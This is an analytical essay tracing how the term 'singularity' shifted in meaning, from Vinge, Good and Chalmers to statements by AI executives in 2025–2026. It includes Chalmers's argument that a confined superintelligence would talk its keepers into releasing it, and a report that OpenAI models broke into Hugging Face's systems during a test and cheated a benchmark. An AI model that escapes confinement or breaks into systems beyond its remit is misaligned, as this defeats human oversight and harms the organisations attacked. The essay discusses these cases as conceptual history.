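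Some of these meanings exclude each other, because progress begins to slow at an inflexion point but never slows in infinite progress. Only infinite progress is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg regretted that critics often dismissed the whole subject because they assumed everyone meant infinite progress.

The list does not include loss of control. The phase transition comes closest, because in some versions people become dependent parts of a larger organism that coordinates them. That would end human primacy, though people could still do well, as cells do in a healthy body. Even the Singularity Institute did not mention loss of control when it defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence".

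Sandberg also showed that a sudden break in history does not require any acceleration. In a model he took from Yudkowsky, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. Suppose machines start at zero and gain one point a year, and nearly everyone scores between 95 and 105. For 95 years people see only more or less stupid machines. Within the next ten years the machines overtake almost everybody, which observers would probably call an explosion.

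Sandberg thought that if mental skills could be copied, the economy would probably grow extremely fast, even if no program was cleverer than a person. Training a surgeon takes decades, whereas copying a program with a surgeon's skill might take minutes.

### The panel of 2008–2009

Vinge had first used the word "singularity" at a 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In 2008 the organization, by then renamed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In its published brief, the AAAI asked members to respond to worries about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity in connection with those worries.

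The 25 members were mostly leading AI researchers, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso, along with the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. They divided into three groups, one on the pace and control of AI, one on its nearer-term disruptions, and one on its ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for genetic engineering.

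Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They listed the three separately, and a reader could consistently accept one and doubt the others. Wiener, for example, had feared that people would lose control of a fast machine without superhuman intelligence.

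The chairs did not explain how a singularity would differ from an intelligence explosion. They took Kurzweil's writings as the best expression of a utopian view of AI, but added that even this view frightens people, often because it seems to involve losing control of the machines. They put the fear of runaway robots, which they blamed on popular novels and films, at the opposite extreme. Vinge's essay fits neither extreme, and they left him out although the brief had named him. By 2009 leading AI researchers could evidently treat the singularity as Kurzweil's hopeful forecast.

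The panel's scepticism is hard to weigh because the chairs didn't say how many members held each view and gave almost none of the reasoning. A 2012 reprint still described the final report as not yet issued. The chairs recommended telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, but they also called for research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which suggests that not everyone thought the question was settled.

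In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. He wrote that, five years after the panel, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. The scepticism of 2009 therefore seems to have rested partly on how slowly the field was moving. The chairs had written that AI scientists found progress somewhat disappointing. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the study of that name, a continuing review of AI's effects on society, back to the panel.

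Vinge wrote a friendly comment for the 2012 reprint of the panel's report. He agreed that better collaboration between people and computers mattered, and thought it the most important way to ensure a good outcome. He wrote that talk about the singularity was "only in part about avoiding disaster", and he expected more and more people to join the effort "mostly for happy reasons". The comment is much more cheerful than his 1993 essay. The engineer Itamar Arel, commenting on the same report, thought that dismissing human-level machines might prove a historic mistake.

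### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, then best known for his work on consciousness, gave the most careful statement of the case. He took up the subject after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense of the word, in which ever-faster change has unpredictable results, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. He used the word in what he called the core sense, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described.

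He then defined three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. **Equivalence.** There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
2. **Extension.** If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
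3. **Amplification.** If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, again within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings.

Chalmers gave two reasons to accept equivalence. The first was that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed enormous luck, and people would observe that it had succeeded whether or not success was likely. Chalmers acknowledged this possibility but did not think it likely. He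 said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Searle had objected that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He pointed out that a machine that merely seemed superintelligent would still transform the world.

The extension premise requires people to build the first AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get a more intelligent result. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but people have no easy way to improve the process to get greater intelligence. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, since a more exact simulation of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent than that brain. A learning program is more promising, because programmers can usually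 improve the program or train it for longer.

Amplification depends on a premise that Good left out in 1965. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if each gain is smaller than the last, and Chalmers thought such diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. He replied that the modest difference between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. But he picked this one case because the design worked, and many people about as gifted as Turing must have designed nothing of the kind.

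Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single, measurable thing, an assumption critics might also deny. It needs only some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible example. Even if programming ability exploded, other traits would explode only if they rise along with it. Skill at science might well do so, while wisdom or happiness might not.

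Chalmers's defeaters included disasters, shortages of energy or money, the unwillingness of people or machines to build successors, and active prevention by governments. He thought unwillingness and active prevention were the most likely. When he discussed defeaters with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not block such research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. Vinge had given the same reason for doubting that a ban would work. Chalmers's argument applies only "absent defeaters", so unlike Good's, it does not assume that people are unable to stop the process.

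### Control as a further question

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, without addressing who will be in charge of it. He took up that question later, under the heading "Negotiating the Singularity", where he asked how people could improve the odds of a good result. He declined to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad overall. He wrote that ending disease would be good and that machines subjugating humans would be bad, at least from the human point of view.

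One of Chalmers's proposals was to give machines the right values. This raised the question that had divided Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 1998, which he traced to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a perfectly rational being could want anything. Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral, in which case an intelligence explosion might bring what Chalmers called a morality explosion. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view. He also thought that if a machine valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, not hostile to it, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

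Chalmers also considered a "leakproof singularity", in which engineers would create the machines inside a simulated world and watch them there. The machines might design ever more intelligent successors without affecting anything outside. If "singularity" meant that people lose control, a leakproof singularity would be a contradiction in terms, but Chalmers rejected it for a different reason. He argued that machines already affect the people who observe them, and that an AI++ that could talk to its keepers would work out what to say to make them release it. Vinge's imprisoned fast thinker would escape in much the same way. Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages, when the machines would be less capable.

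Like Sandberg, Chalmers quoted Good's famous paragraph without the condition that the machine be docile. He spent many pages on the danger, so it is very unlikely that he meant to hide it.

Two years later, the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* brought advocates and critics together. In their introduction, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) described the singularity as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. They distinguished a scenario in which software minds improve themselves until they surpass people from one in which people enhance themselves into a posthuman race. The editors conceded that writers disagreed even about whether the singularity was an event or a period, and that this cast doubt on the idea's coherence. They sent contributors fifteen questions, beginning with what exactly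 the hypothesis claims.

Eden and colleagues chose the book's essays by two features they found in every account, acceleration and discontinuity. These work as an editor's rule but less well as a definition. Vinge had said in Hanson's 1998 debate that near-vertical progress was only a plausible side effect, and Sandberg's straight-line takeover involves no acceleration, so the definition would exclude both accounts. Like Chalmers, the editors counted danger among the consequences of superhuman intelligence, calling those consequences "conceivably dire" and quoting Turing's remark about machines taking control.

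### The institute gives up its name

The Singularity Summits ran every year from 2006 to 2012, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold them to Singularity University, which Kurzweil and Diamandis had founded. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 it announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013), or MIRI.

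The stated reason was therefore branding, and the institute did not say in that announcement that the word had become too cheerful. Still, it is telling that the word stayed with the school, which taught executives to profit from fast-improving technology, and not with the institute, which tried to stop superhuman machines from killing everyone.

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave another reason for the bland new name in MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013). After some market research, he reported that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow. The institute now wanted to attract researchers more than it had before. Under Muehlhauser, it stopped holding large public events and concentrated on the mathematics of safe AI, and it described its new website as reflecting a move away from "movement-building".

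Yudkowsky explained on his website that the word "singularity" had meant something much narrower when he founded the institute, and that the kind he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He was objecting to Kurzweil's version in particular. He dropped the word, but in 2016 Scientific American still promised readers his "idiosyncratic vision of the Singularity" in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

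The change was mostly in the label. The *FAI FAQ draft*, a draft question-and-answer page about safe AI, answers "What is the Singularity?" partly with a paragraph about how computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year. The same paragraph appears on MIRI's site as an answer to "What is the intelligence explosion?" Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon likewise used Good's phrase in the title of their 2012 chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*. They contrasted a controlled intelligence explosion with an uncontrolled one, so for them, too, the term did not imply that people would keep or lose control.

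### Bostrom and "the control problem"

Nick Bostrom did the most to give the subject a new vocabulary. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of him, traces his ideas to the 1990s, when he joined a "quasi-utopian movement" that expected the singularity, so he knew the word's associations firsthand. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he said he would avoid the word because people had used it confusedly in many different senses and it had acquired an almost religious air of techno-utopianism. Most of this was irrelevant to his argument, and he thought more precise terms would be clearer.

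Bostrom's complaint that the word is confusing is better supported than his complaint that it sounds utopian, which is a matter of tone. Sandberg had counted nine meanings, so a philosopher who used the word to defend one claim would also suggest eight others. Vinge's essay, which Bostrom credited with popularising the idea, had discussed human extinction, so the hopeful associations came mainly from later writers. Bostrom could have tried to reclaim the word for the older warning, but he would have had to explain it to every new reader who already knew Kurzweil's version.

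The warning was as stark under its new name as before. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Vinge had made the same point using rabbits. But Bostrom wrote that people have one advantage over gorillas, because they make the first move. He asked whether they could set up the first machine so that an intelligence explosion would be survivable, which he called "a controlled detonation".

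He used the term "control problem" for the task of ensuring that such a machine does what its makers want, and sorted the proposed solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for example by confining it, as Drexler had suggested. Motivation selection shapes the machine's goals, which was the aim of Yudkowsky's work after 2001. "Control problem" suits people worried about losing control better than "singularity" does, because it describes their worry directly and implies that a solution might exist.

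Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, put the same idea in the subtitle of *Human Compatible* (2019), "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". Russell criticized the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and it finds the best way to achieve it. If they leave out something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage to it. Wiener had said much the same in 1960. Russell proposed that engineers instead build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from how people behave.

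Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it lets the owner stop any plan she dislikes, the bad case is worth 0 and the expected value rises to 6. A machine that was certain of the plan's value would gain nothing by letting her stop it.

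The calculation assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one. But people often misjudge their own interests, and they might not understand a superhuman machine's plans. The machine would also have less reason to ask the owner as it learned more about her preferences. Russell's proposal therefore works best while people still know something that the machine does not.

Some writers kept the older word, "singularity". Murray Shanahan, a specialist in cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, called his 2015 introduction to the subject *The Technological Singularity* and left open whether to expect "apocalypse or utopia". In *The Singularity Principles* (2022), the futurist David Wood defined the singularity partly by the moment when humans are no longer the most intelligent species. He worried that people would fail to change how they manage technology before it arrived.

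## Company leaders say the singularity has begun, 2023–2026

Company leaders first joined in warning the public about AI in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement with hundreds of researchers. The statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not use the word "singularity". By the end of 2026, several company leaders had said that the singularity was near or had begun, and most sounded pleased about it.

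Altman was undecided at first. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story online: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He offered two readings, one of which was that nobody can know when the critical moment of a takeoff happens.

### Altman's gentle version

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted on his blog on 10 June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought people had already built systems that were smarter than humans in many ways, and were close to building superintelligence. On this account the runaway began before any superhuman mind existed, whereas Good and Vinge had said a superhuman mind would start it.

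Altman described three feedback loops: AI tools help researchers build better AI, the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may soon build other robots. He said that if researchers could do ten years' work in a year, or a month, progress would obviously be very different. He conceded that this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) left out this qualification and reported him as saying that humanity had passed the point "at which AI begins to improve itself".

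Altman differs most from Vinge in how he expects the change to feel. In the 2030s, he wrote, people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear but thought people would adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that living through it will probably be "impressive but manageable", because the curve of technological progress always looks vertical to someone looking forward and flat to someone looking back.

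That is true of any exponential curve. If a quantity doubles every year, it is always about a thousand times larger than it was ten years earlier and about a thousandth of what it will be ten years later. No date on the curve is special, so none can be an event horizon. Altman's two images therefore conflict, unless by "event horizon" he meant only that people could no longer turn back.

The black hole comparison suits Altman better in another way, because according to general relativity, an astronaut who falls into a very large black hole notices nothing unusual as she crosses the horizon. Vinge had placed his observer outside the horizon, unable to see in, whereas Altman places his readers inside, where they find things "much less weird" than they expected. He did not extend the comparison to what happens next, when the astronaut is unavoidably drawn to the centre and dies.

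He kept only a little of the idea that people cannot predict what comes after the singularity. He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but he also forecast systems with original insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

Altman put "solve the alignment problem" first on his to-do list, but he did not say that people had lost control or would lose it. He meant that developers should be able to guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Only then should they make superintelligence cheap and share it widely. This condition resembles Good's condition that the machine be docile, but Altman announced the takeoff before anyone had met it.

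In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Both men think someone must solve alignment, but they disagree about what to expect if nobody makes a special effort. Altman's essay gives no reason to think that anyone will solve alignment before superintelligence arrives.

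### "Now, like, in the singularity"

Altman went further thirteen months later, on 25 July 2026, when he said on Ti Morse's podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as adding that he had been waiting for this his whole life and thought it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Ten years earlier, he and his colleagues had talked about it over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

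The episode came out four days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Most news reports covered the two events together.

The headline of James (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, continues "two weeks after OpenAI models cheated a benchmark". Others treated the break-in as evidence for Altman's claim. HotNews.ro's *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea”*, a Romanian report based on one in Business Insider, described the singularity as AI that outgrows human intelligence and develops at a pace people can hardly anticipate or control, and said this had seemed to be the case the week before.

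In the break-in, people temporarily lost control of machines in one place. It did not take a superhuman mind, since human hackers also break into companies. The system involved was closer to the machine Wiener feared in 1960, which works fast and carries out its instructions literally. The break-in also did not show that people had lost control of AI development. According to Xataka's *Ya estamos en la singularidad de la IA*, OpenAI paused the training of the unreleased model while it worked out how to secure its test environment.

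Altman was also less optimistic than the headlines suggested. The News' *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’* reports that he thought AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point, but that people were now in a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another". A few days earlier, on a different podcast, he had admitted that it might be time to slow AI development so that society could absorb it. Xataka reports that he did not know how to do this without seeming to take over the regulators. He called the Hugging Face affair the first security incident he had felt viscerally.

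Someone can expect a good outcome, think the near future will be decisive and still want development to slow down. But people mostly repeated the phrase "hugely positive" and his remark that some other companies' visions of the future were "quite terrifying" and that he would push against them.

### Musk, Hassabis and the Collisons

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, had made the same announcement in January 2026. "We have entered the singularity", he said, as quoted in *Welcome to the singularity*, a *Fortune* magazine article (Kahn, 2026). In that sentence, he made no claim about superhuman minds, prediction or control, and did not say whether the news was good.

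Kahn writes that Musk and Altman have both spoken of an eventual need for people to merge with computers, as "our only hope for controlling superintelligent machines". Kurzweil had presented the merger as the fulfilment of human history. Anyone who sees it as the only hope must expect people to lose control of the machines if it fails or comes too late.

Hassabis was more cautious. He said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which suggests that most of the change is still some way off. Xataka reports that he said this at the close of Google's developer conference in May, while Kahn reports that he said it on a Stanford University podcast. He may well have used the phrase twice. According to HotNews.ro, he also predicted that AI might change the world a hundred times as much as the Industrial Revolution. This describes only the size of the change, which could be very good or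 very bad.

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote in an August letter to investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", and that they had run the company on that basis since then. They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups were up 50 percent on the year before, the biggest jump in its history. Stripe also said the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. Much of the growth in new businesses seems to come from people working alone. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analyzed Census Bureau data and found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed about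 flat.

These figures are striking, but any tool that let one person do the work of several would produce them. A rise in the growth rate from one year to the next is also compatible with every curve in this history. The rate could fall back, keep rising, or stay at its new level, which would make growth exponential. And if a company can make plans on the basis that the singularity began on 1 January, it has evidently not reached Vinge's prediction limit.

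### Clark's lecture in Bangkok

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, gave the fullest statement of the year. On 17 October 2026 he delivered the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He published the text as "Inside the Event Horizon" in issue 477 of his weekly newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026).

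Clark said that researchers and science-fiction authors had long forecast a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that "it is hard for humans to keep up". They called this the singularity, and he believed that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had begun. He then quoted two passages from Vinge's 1993 essay. In one, Vinge expects progress to be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. In the other, he defines the singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Clark did not quote Vinge's line about a runaway "beyond any hope of control".

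His own definition therefore concerns pace. Kahn later attributed it to Vinge, for whom very rapid progress was only a likely side effect.

Most of the evidence in the lecture came from tests of scientific ability. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions, appeared in January 2025, the best AI system scored 8 percent. By October 2026 the best score was 67.7 percent. The top score on FrontierMath, a collection of hard math problems, had risen from 2 percent to 94 percent since November 2024. Such tests can show that machines have passed a given level, but they can't show runaway progress, because scores must level off as they approach 100 percent.

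Clark's last example, a test called TheoPhysEval, was better. Physicists around the world had written its fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to score in the high eighties percent, but it rejected some of the official answers as wrong. When the physicists checked, they found subtle errors in several of their own calculations, and the final score was 49 out of 50. Suvrat Raju, a physicist who wrote about the results, said he knew of no individual who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI.

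This is evidence of superhuman ability in one field, since no single physicist could match the performance. It falls short of Good's ultraintelligent machine because people chose the problems, and Good's machine would also have to be better than people at choosing which problems are worth solving.

Clark also described economic modelling by Anthropic in which American national income might reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030 if AI systems could complete a broad range of tasks on their own and businesses adopted them quickly. He admitted that this sounded outlandish. *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, a report of the lecture by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, puts the current figure at a little over 30 trillion, so the economy would have to grow by roughly 10 percent a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, though China's economy grew about that fast for three decades after 1980.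 The forecast is for finite growth, and it uses an economic model to describe a period in which, by the definition Clark had just quoted, people must discard their models.

Clark expected people to stay in charge of the work. He said every human scientist would become more important, with hundreds or thousands of artificial experts to supervise. The world has about ten million scientists, and he imagined a billion or ten billion virtual ones working under them. With a billion, each person would supervise a hundred and could give each one 24 minutes in a forty-hour week. With ten billion, that falls to less than two and a half minutes. A supervisor with so little time will mostly approve what she sees, so people could lose control of the work even if every machine obeyed them.

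He seems to have been aware of the problem, because he told his audience that AI systems may soon invent scientific instruments suited to their own way of working, and that people will have to decide whether they need to understand them.

In the newsletter, Clark explained that he had concentrated on the benefits and would write more about the risks in later issues. But the lecture contains many warnings. Clark said that AI that can do biology can help make biological weapons, and that AI that does AI research needs extreme care, "because otherwise we could lose control of the technology". He called for "unusual and serious rules" for the companies building it, including his own, and for restraint in how fast they go. He thought people had only a handful of years to become wise enough.

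He said that the singularity was here and warned that people could still lose control, so he cannot have meant the word to include losing control. Vinge's essay also leaves loss of control out of the word's meaning.

The day before, Clark had sounded much more alarmed. On a panel at the same meetings, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, compared AI to a racing car that needs barriers to keep it from killing people when it leaves the track. KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) reports Clark's answer: "I think it's Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars." He found it remarkable that the law regulates his children's toys more than the superintelligence he works on. He still thought it was possible to "get our arms around it" if people took it seriously.

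He had struck the same balance in a lecture at Oxford in May. tportal's *Suosnivač Anthropica*, a Croatian report that relies on the *Guardian*, says he told students about plausible scenarios in which AI has a "non-zero chance" of killing everyone on the planet. He thought it would be better to slow down, but did not expect rival companies and countries to do so. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, printed the lecture with a short story about what "a positive singularity" might look like. His use of "positive" suggests that he did not think a singularity would necessarily be good.

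TVN24 noted that the Bangkok lecture came as Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, at a value that might reach two trillion dollars. A company about to sell shares has reason to talk up the power of its product and the wealth it will bring, but less reason to ask for strict rules on itself, unless it expects them to hurt its competitors more.

### What the announcements claim

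The table sets these statements against the ideas that earlier writers had combined under the one word.

| Speaker | Runaway | Superhuman intelligence | Prediction limit | Loss of control | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Begun, in "larval" form | Close | Slight | Not claimed | Hopeful, if people solve alignment |
| Musk, January 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
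| Hassabis, May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | An enormous change, good or bad |
| Altman, July 2026 | Steady exponential progress | Not stated | The curve can go either way | Not claimed | "Hugely positive" |
| The Collisons, August 2026 | Faster business growth | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clark, October 2026 | Faster science, and AI that helps to build AI | In some sciences | Quoted from Vinge, but he forecasts anyway | A danger still ahead | Great wealth and "potentially great peril" |

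Nobody in the table says that people have already lost control. An executive who said his company could not control its product would risk lawsuits and perhaps a criminal investigation, so this silence is weak evidence of what the speakers privately think. Most of the speakers also leave out superhuman intelligence, which Vinge called the essence of the singularity. Nearly all of them say that change is fast, which puts them closer to Kurzweil's 2005 definition than to Vinge's.

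### The doubters

HotNews.ro reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had recently dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and made up. Few people have earned more from AI than Huang, so commercial interest does not always lead people to talk of a singularity. A chip seller may prefer that customers and their governments think of AI as an ordinary industry.

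Researchers had more specific objections. The University of Sydney published a reply by Riemer and Peter (2026), *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, and they promised in its headline to explain why Altman was wrong. *What is the AI singularity?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites several researchers who point out that current models still depend on people for their objectives, computers and training methods.

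Dependence on human training methods is a stronger objection than dependence on computers. Every mind depends on something, and Good's first ultraintelligent machine would also have run on hardware that people built. But if people still have to find each improvement, machines are not yet designing better machines on their own, as Good described. Altman had conceded this by using the word "larval", so the objection does not refute his 2025 claim, only a stronger one. Whether it refutes his 2026 claim depends on what he meant by "in", which he did not explain.

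That summer, researchers from Princeton and several other institutions tested the point directly. They gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. The agents solved the engineering problems but produced no original contribution, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, one of them strongly.

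In *Import AI 467*, Clark described the experiment and concluded that "the singularity could be delayed". In the same issue he discussed what would happen to the price of computing "as we get deeper into the singularity". He was using the word both for an event that might come late and for a period already under way. By October he had dropped the first use. His change of mind was reasonable, because AI systems had produced a large amount of new mathematics in the meantime, and he had said that creativity was the AI ability to watch for. But people will not settle many arguments with a term that can be used in both senses in one newsletter.

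Xataka complained that neither Altman nor anyone else in the industry has set a threshold for telling whether the singularity has begun. In its report on Altman's podcast remark, IBTimes UK says that traders on Polymarket, a betting website, saw only an 11 percent chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) by the end of the year. People can be in the singularity before superhuman minds exist if the word means a period of unusually fast progress, but not if it requires such minds.

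### What reference works and newspapers mean by the word

Hopeful executives do not seem to have changed the popular meaning of the singularity, since the definition in Wikipedia, the best-known reference work, came to emphasize danger more. In the early 2010s, Wikipedia defined the technological singularity by the emergence of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people could not predict events. This was very close to Vinge's own definition. By the early 2020s, the article's first sentence no longer mentioned superhuman intelligence. It described technological growth that becomes "uncontrollable and irreversible" and has unforeseeable consequences for civilization.

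Two other reference works do not make control part of the meaning. Britannica describes a radical and unpredictable change in which AI surpasses human intelligence and the boundary between people and computers may vanish, a description that owes a good deal to Kurzweil. Oxford's online dictionary describes a dramatic and irreversible change to humanity.

News reports from the second half of 2026 mostly side with Wikipedia.

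| Outlet | How it explains the singularity | Mentions control? |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News, July | AI can improve itself, and the rapid progress may be hard to control fully | Yes |
| Fortune (2026), July | AI surpasses humans | No |
| Khaleej Times, July | AI-driven progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it reliably | Yes |
| IBTimes UK, July | AI surpasses people and improves itself faster than they can predict or control | Yes |
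| The News, July | AI surpasses people and improves itself so fast that further progress is hard to control | Yes |
| HotNews.ro, July | AI surpasses people and develops at a pace they can hardly anticipate or control | Yes |
| Xataka, July | Each machine designs a better successor until they leave people behind | No |
| TVN24, October | AI develops faster than people's ability to keep control of it | Yes |
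| Kahn, November | AI drives change faster than humans can keep up | No |

Six of the nine articles mention control. Journalists borrow definitions from one another and from Wikipedia, and the phrase "predict or control" recurs too exactly to be a coincidence, so the six are not independent evidence. Nine articles are far too few to measure public usage, but they do show that the frightening sense of the word remained in use after Altman gave it a cheerful one, even in articles about him.

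Most of the six mean that progress itself becomes hard to control. Only TVN24 clearly means that people lose control of the AI, and it applied that meaning to Clark's lecture, although Clark had defined the singularity by the pace of science. The same report says Clark thinks people still have control. Read literally, it therefore describes him as seeing signs of a moment that he believed had not yet come.

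Altman's announcement doesn't fit these definitions either. If the singularity is the point at which people can no longer control progress, he was saying that people had lost control and that this was awesome, which he plainly did not mean. The News tried to reconcile his announcement with the definitions by contrasting "traditional depictions", in which superintelligent AI escapes human control, with Altman's picture of a gradual and mostly positive process. Those depictions come more from films than from Vinge, whose definition never required AI to escape human control.

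Company leaders now describe the singularity much more hopefully, and they use the word to mean only fast progress. The press has kept the old worry and made it part of the definition, which neither Good nor Vinge did. A likely reason is that warnings about AI became common in newspapers from about 2014, when Bostrom's book appeared, and journalists used the one word their readers already knew.

### Where the warning went

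People who want governments to act on the danger now mostly use terms other than "singularity". The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who did much to develop modern neural networks, chairs the report. He signed the extinction statement in 2023 and has warned ever since that people may build machines they cannot control. In June 2025, the month of Altman's essay, he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, to design AI that has no goals of its own.

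In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The statement, which Clark reprinted in full, begins with the hope that AI could help create a dramatically better future, and then warns of "a real risk" that AI development will speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

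That clause describes a runaway, a limit on understanding and a loss of control over machines. The next paragraph adds a loss of control over the process, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. Good had given the same reason in 1998 when he compared people to lemmings. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. They covered nearly everything Vinge had feared in 1993 but did not use the word "singularity".

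Good's phrase has lasted better among specialists. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wrote a paper with Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others about the prospect of an "intelligence explosion". A month later Clark spoke to the bankers in Bangkok about the singularity.

To some extent, Good's term is now associated with danger and Vinge's with promise. "Intelligence explosion" sounds dangerous, and it names a mechanism that researchers can study and try to slow down. "Singularity" has appeared on the cover of *Time* and in the name of a business school, and it suits a podcast or a letter to investors. This reverses the original contrast, since Good's 1965 paper is more hopeful than Vinge's 1993 essay.

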